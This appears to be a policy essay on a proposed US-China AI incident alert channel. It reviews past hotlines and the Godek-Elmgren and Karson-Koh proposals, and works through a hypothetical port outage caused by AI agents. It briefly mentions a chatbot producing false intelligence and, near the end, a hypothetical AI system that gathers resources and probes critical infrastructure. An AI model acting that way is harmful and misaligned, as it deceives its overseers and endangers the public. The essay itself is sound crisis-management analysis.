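| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry still called it AI. Trump uses the new term for all AI, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official reading the American text during the port outage might not know whether the term covers a shipping firm's booking agents.

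The Chinese announcement also said the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If they do, Beijing will have two lines to choose from when it cannot tell whether an incident is civilian or military.

On 10 November Bessent said that the US and China would use talks in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI.

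Bessent announced a more specific result the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions, and neither account mentions the incident channel.

This promise requires less than it seems to. This spring, a chatbot's false report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Because people were involved throughout, the boarding would have met Bessent's condition even if nobody had checked the intelligence.

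The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was open.

### Who would answer, and what would they owe?

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz had pointed out in September that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to justify an alert. The clearest indication is EconoTimes's report that Bessent wants each country to be able to alert the other quickly when a serious incident involves "its models".

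That phrase could refer to models that a country's companies developed, that run on its territory, or that its citizens use. On the first reading, Washington would have to warn Beijing about the port outage because an American company built the model, but the company might learn of the outage after Beijing did. Beijing would also be responsible for Chinese models that anyone can download, including copies it cannot monitor.

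Karson and Koh avoid the question of ownership by defining an incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The port outage probably qualifies, but the near-boarding of the Chinese ship probably does not, because officials corrected the error before anything happened. Yet the near-boarding is the kind of event Beijing would most want to hear about. Chinese analysts cited it as a reason for cooperation on AI safety in Feng (2026), *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, a story in the state-run *Global Times*. A threshold that covered near misses would oblige Washington to tell Beijing about embarrassing mistakes with classified intelligence, and few American officials would agree to that.

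No publicly known rule requires the government that receives an alert to acknowledge it, preserve any records or switch anything off. Lonergan stresses that the arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification.

### How earlier lines performed

Washington and Beijing already have ways to reach each other in a crisis, but Beijing has several times declined to use them. Karson and Koh list unanswered calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001.

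The embassy bombing closely resembles the port case. The United States said it had hit the building by mistake because of faulty targeting information, and Beijing did not believe this explanation. After the port outage, Washington might again have an innocent explanation for serious damage to Chinese property, and Beijing might again dismiss it.

The two defence ministries have a separate line, the Defense Telephone Link. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on it. The Chinese military did not connect the call, according to Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat. Kimmel warns in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way. Even when both sides are willing to talk, a call requires 48 hours' notice, longer than Beijing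 would wait after the port outage.

Karson and Koh think politics explains the unanswered calls better than equipment does, because Beijing has cut off contact to show displeasure. If they are right, a faster line would not get more calls answered. The channel's record may be better than it looks, though, because calls that quietly settle a problem seldom make the news.

Regular meetings have lasted better. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, officers from the two countries meet to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. The agreement did not prevent the Hainan collision. Beijing cancelled the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Officers resumed them in April 2024, after a gap of about 20 months at a time of high tension.

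### The Godek-Elmgren proposal

In Godek and Elmgren, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, the maritime talks serve as a model for a permanent body on AI. Karson Elmgren is also the first author of the Karson and Koh proposal, which concentrates on the alert line. The dialogue would have four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
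- routinely exchanging information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
- setting up procedures for notifying the other side of an incident
- consulting afterwards and reviewing what happened

The functions depend on one another. If the two sides had never agreed on what counted as an incident, the port's engineers would not know whether to send an alert. If they had exchanged nothing before the outage, the alert would be the first message of its kind that anyone in Washington had read. A review afterwards would let both sides correct the form or the threshold before the next incident.

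Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group with military and non-military subgroups, which would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world. These channels would suit a scenario in a 2024 Lawfare article, in which an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea and Washington wants the Chinese military to know that the malfunction was unintentional.

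Godek and Elmgren draw three conditions for success from past dialogues: regular meetings, a narrow scope, and practical or strategic value for both sides. This is a fair reading of the maritime talks, but those talks had an easier subject, because both crews in an encounter at sea can see each other and keep their own records. After the port outage, most of the evidence about intent would be in the United States.

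Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department, supported by the testers at CAISI, could run the American side of an alert line. The department already hosts the centre that exchanges nuclear notifications with Russia. For the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. The regulator has technical staff and is close to the top leadership, so a warning might reach someone who could act on it without first going up through a ministry.

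Each choice has a drawback. In practice, Bessent's Treasury has led the American side of the talks. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricts China's access to chips. The Chinese regulator has power over the companies whose engineers would have to explain what their models did, so the engineers may not want to be frank with it.

The two also prefer civilian agencies because they expect political shocks to disrupt military contacts more. There is little evidence for this, and Kimmel records that China suspended climate talks and law enforcement dialogues along with the military ones in 2022.

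### What are the talks for?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, wanted the official US-China talks to take up "pacing", a deliberate slowing of the most advanced AI development. It argued that important groups might ignore the idea until at least one of the two governments treated it as a possibility, and that a deal would need shared self-interest but not trust.

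Kimmel doubts that Beijing would agree. He thinks it may see such proposals as a covert way to contain China, and points out that, while behind in nuclear weapons, it is racing for parity instead of negotiating limits. Washington seems no more willing. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Limits could also discourage a government from reporting an incident. If the two countries had agreed to keep certain abilities out of their models, warning that a model had escaped could amount to admitting a violation. The drawback of leaving limits out is that the channel could help only after something had gone wrong.

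Others see the line mainly as a tool for managing crises. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a hotline in October modeled on the Cold War line to Moscow, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). Her framework would also have AI companies report serious failures. That could matter as much as the line itself, because a government can only pass on warnings about failures it knows of, and Karson and Koh consider incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries.

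Lonergan takes a more modest view of the channel, classing it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes each side more transparent to the other and so may reduce the risk of accidental escalation. On this view, exchanging information is worthwhile even if nobody ever sends an alert. Singer would start with methods of testing models for extreme risks. He sees more common ground than in 2024, partly because an Anthropic co-founder found that a Shanghai laboratory's test results were similar to his own company's.

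Sceptics in Washington think Beijing gains from talks that change nothing. Kimmel concedes that both governments may want to talk without acting, perhaps to fill out a list of summit results. He also asked seven former officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, namely nuclear risk and the use of new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The second group was more hopeful about nearly everything. A sample of thirteen people drawn from one diplomat's contacts and their referrals proves little, but the officials' pessimism is based on their experience of negotiating with China.

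In the port outage, crisis management and routine exchange are hard to separate. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for the two capitals to form a habit of talking, and an hour-by-hour account of the outage shows the value of that habit most clearly.

### The port outage with officials alone

Suppose the port's control system fails at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday in January, 1 p.m. on Monday in Washington. China's leaders want to decide by 8 p.m. whether to retaliate.

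By 3 a.m. the engineers know that somebody has broken in. The security services advise telling Washington nothing, and without an agreed threshold, nobody has grounds to overrule them. At 9 a.m. a diplomat sends a message through the channel, saying that an American AI model has attacked a Chinese port and demanding an explanation. The message contains no network addresses because nobody had authority to release them.

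The American on duty asks colleagues whether the US government was responsible and asks the company to investigate. Without addresses or times, the company has little to search for. Its lawyers also want to know whether it may show a customer's records to a foreign government.

At 5 p.m. Washington replies that it had no part in the outage and is investigating. Beijing would have expected this reply whether or not it was true. As far as anyone knows, the agents are still running, so every hour of delay puts another port at risk. Nobody in this version has been lazy or dishonest, and the channel has worked as described in the one sentence published about it.

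### The same outage with a standing technical group

Suppose the two governments had set up a group of engineers a year earlier and agreed on its terms, forms and permissions in advance. One possible design follows.

Under the channel's terms, either side opens an alert when it suspects that AI agents have disabled an essential service. The sender does not have to know who is responsible, and sending an alert does not count as an accusation. The other side must acknowledge the alert within 30 minutes, without this being treated as an admission.

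On the form, the sender states when the activity began, which addresses it came from, whether it is continuing, and what information they are withholding. Each government has cleared its engineers to send those details without further approval. The largest AI companies have agreed to search their logs for the reported addresses at any hour, suspend any matching account, and preserve its records.

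At 3:15 a.m. a Chinese engineer sends the form with twelve addresses. An American engineer she knows from monthly drills acknowledges it at 3:30. The agents left an access key on one of the port's machines, and by mid-afternoon the company has used the key to find the account.

The Americans could then tell the Chinese team that the company will suspend the account at 3:40 p.m. and ask it to watch the port's connections. If the commands stop at 3:40, Beijing will have seen for itself that the Americans found the right account and are dealing with the agents that hit the port. That would be more persuasive than a denial, but it would not settle who gave the orders, since whoever launched an attack can also call it off.

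At 6 p.m. both teams send their leaders the same page. They name the model, confirm that the known agents have stopped, and say that nobody yet knows who was using the account or what the user had asked for. They add that they can compare their separate lists of commands within two days but may need weeks to determine intent.

Beijing still doesn't know whether this was an attack. But waiting is now much less risky, because the known agents can do no more damage and Beijing knows when to expect the next piece of evidence. The leadership may still retaliate, though it would do so knowing that its own engineers had asked for two more days.

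### What each feature would fix

| Feature | Past failure it addresses | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that accuse nobody | A 2015 US-China pledge on cyber theft, which depended on each side's "intent" | Leaders who have already blamed the other side in public |
| Required acknowledgement | The unanswered calls; Norway's lost rocket notice of 1995 | An order from above not to reply |
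| Data cleared in advance | The 48-hour notice for defence calls; the gag on Wuhan's laboratories in 2020 | A government that withdraws permission, or a company that refuses |
| Monthly drills | Lines that officials rarely used before a crisis | A boycott like that of 2022 |
| Separate national findings | The 2021 inquiry into COVID-19, which relied on Chinese data | A genuine log of an attack that a government ordered |
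| One page for both leaderships | The Norwegian fax of 1997, which did not stop the American accusation | Leaders who read it and decide on other grounds |

Political orders are the most serious threat because they could disable several of these features at once. The governments could agree to keep the technical group working when they suspend other contacts. Karson and Koh also want the channel formally recognized, partly to show that both governments treat AI incidents as a shared risk. But Beijing could break such an agreement as easily as it ignored the Pentagon's call about the balloon in 2023, and no agreement can make a Chinese engineer answer after her leaders have told her not to. The best protection may be that the side whose port is down needs the other's help. Beijing gave up little by ignoring the balloon call, but if it stayed silent after the port outage, it could lose a second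 port.

Karson and Koh would send clearly adversarial incidents involving a state through other mechanisms, which keeps the engineers out of a dispute they cannot settle but creates another gap. In the first hours of the port outage, nobody knows whether it is an accident or an attack, so a hard rule would let either government close the channel just by calling it an attack. It would be safer to keep the alert open until both sides have exchanged their technical records, whatever their diplomats say.

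Either side could also abuse the alerts. Beijing might invent an outage to learn who was behind an address that interested its police, and Washington might do the same to map a Chinese company's customers. The companies could reduce this risk by giving the customer's name to their own government and telling the other side only whether they had found a match and whether they had suspended the account. Beijing would then be able to check less.

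The group would have much less to offer if the agents had run on a downloaded model, because Beijing could not watch the commands stop. The engineers could still warn other ports and ask cloud companies to look for the machines.

Some crises would also move too fast for any group to respond. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from members of an unofficial dialogue that AI interference with a nuclear command network could leave minutes to decide. The American engineer in the example took 15 minutes to acknowledge a form. In such an emergency, only measures already in place would help, such as an understanding that neither side treats an unexplained fault in its command network as proof of an attack.

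### Would a third country help?

Karson and Koh want to keep the channel bilateral because the United States and China lead in advanced AI, and each additional party would bring its own politics and make coordination harder. They would leave room to admit others later.

A Chinese leader who cannot be seen taking an American call might still accept a message from a host such as Singapore or Switzerland. In 2020, China similarly let in no team from the US CDC but admitted two American scientists as members of the WHO's mission.

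The host could serve as a notary. American and Chinese companies could send it cryptographic hashes of their logs every hour, and it would record when each one arrived. The two governments would need to trust only those recorded times, not the host's opinion about the port. The host would be of little use as a judge, because it would know only what the two sides told it, and both might suspect it of wanting peace more than the truth.

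Relaying messages through the host would take longer than sending them directly, and there are few hours to spare in the port example. It might be sensible to use a direct line for alerts and keep the host as a backup if one side stops answering. The host could also provide a meeting place, although Chinese engineers might need permission to travel there too.

Other countries would sometimes have to take part. If the port agents were running on a rented computer in a third country, only that country's police could seize it. The Lawfare article describes a harder hypothetical case, in which a laboratory in a third country builds an advanced system that starts gathering resources and probing critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing could warn each other within minutes, but neither would hold the records or be able to switch the system off.
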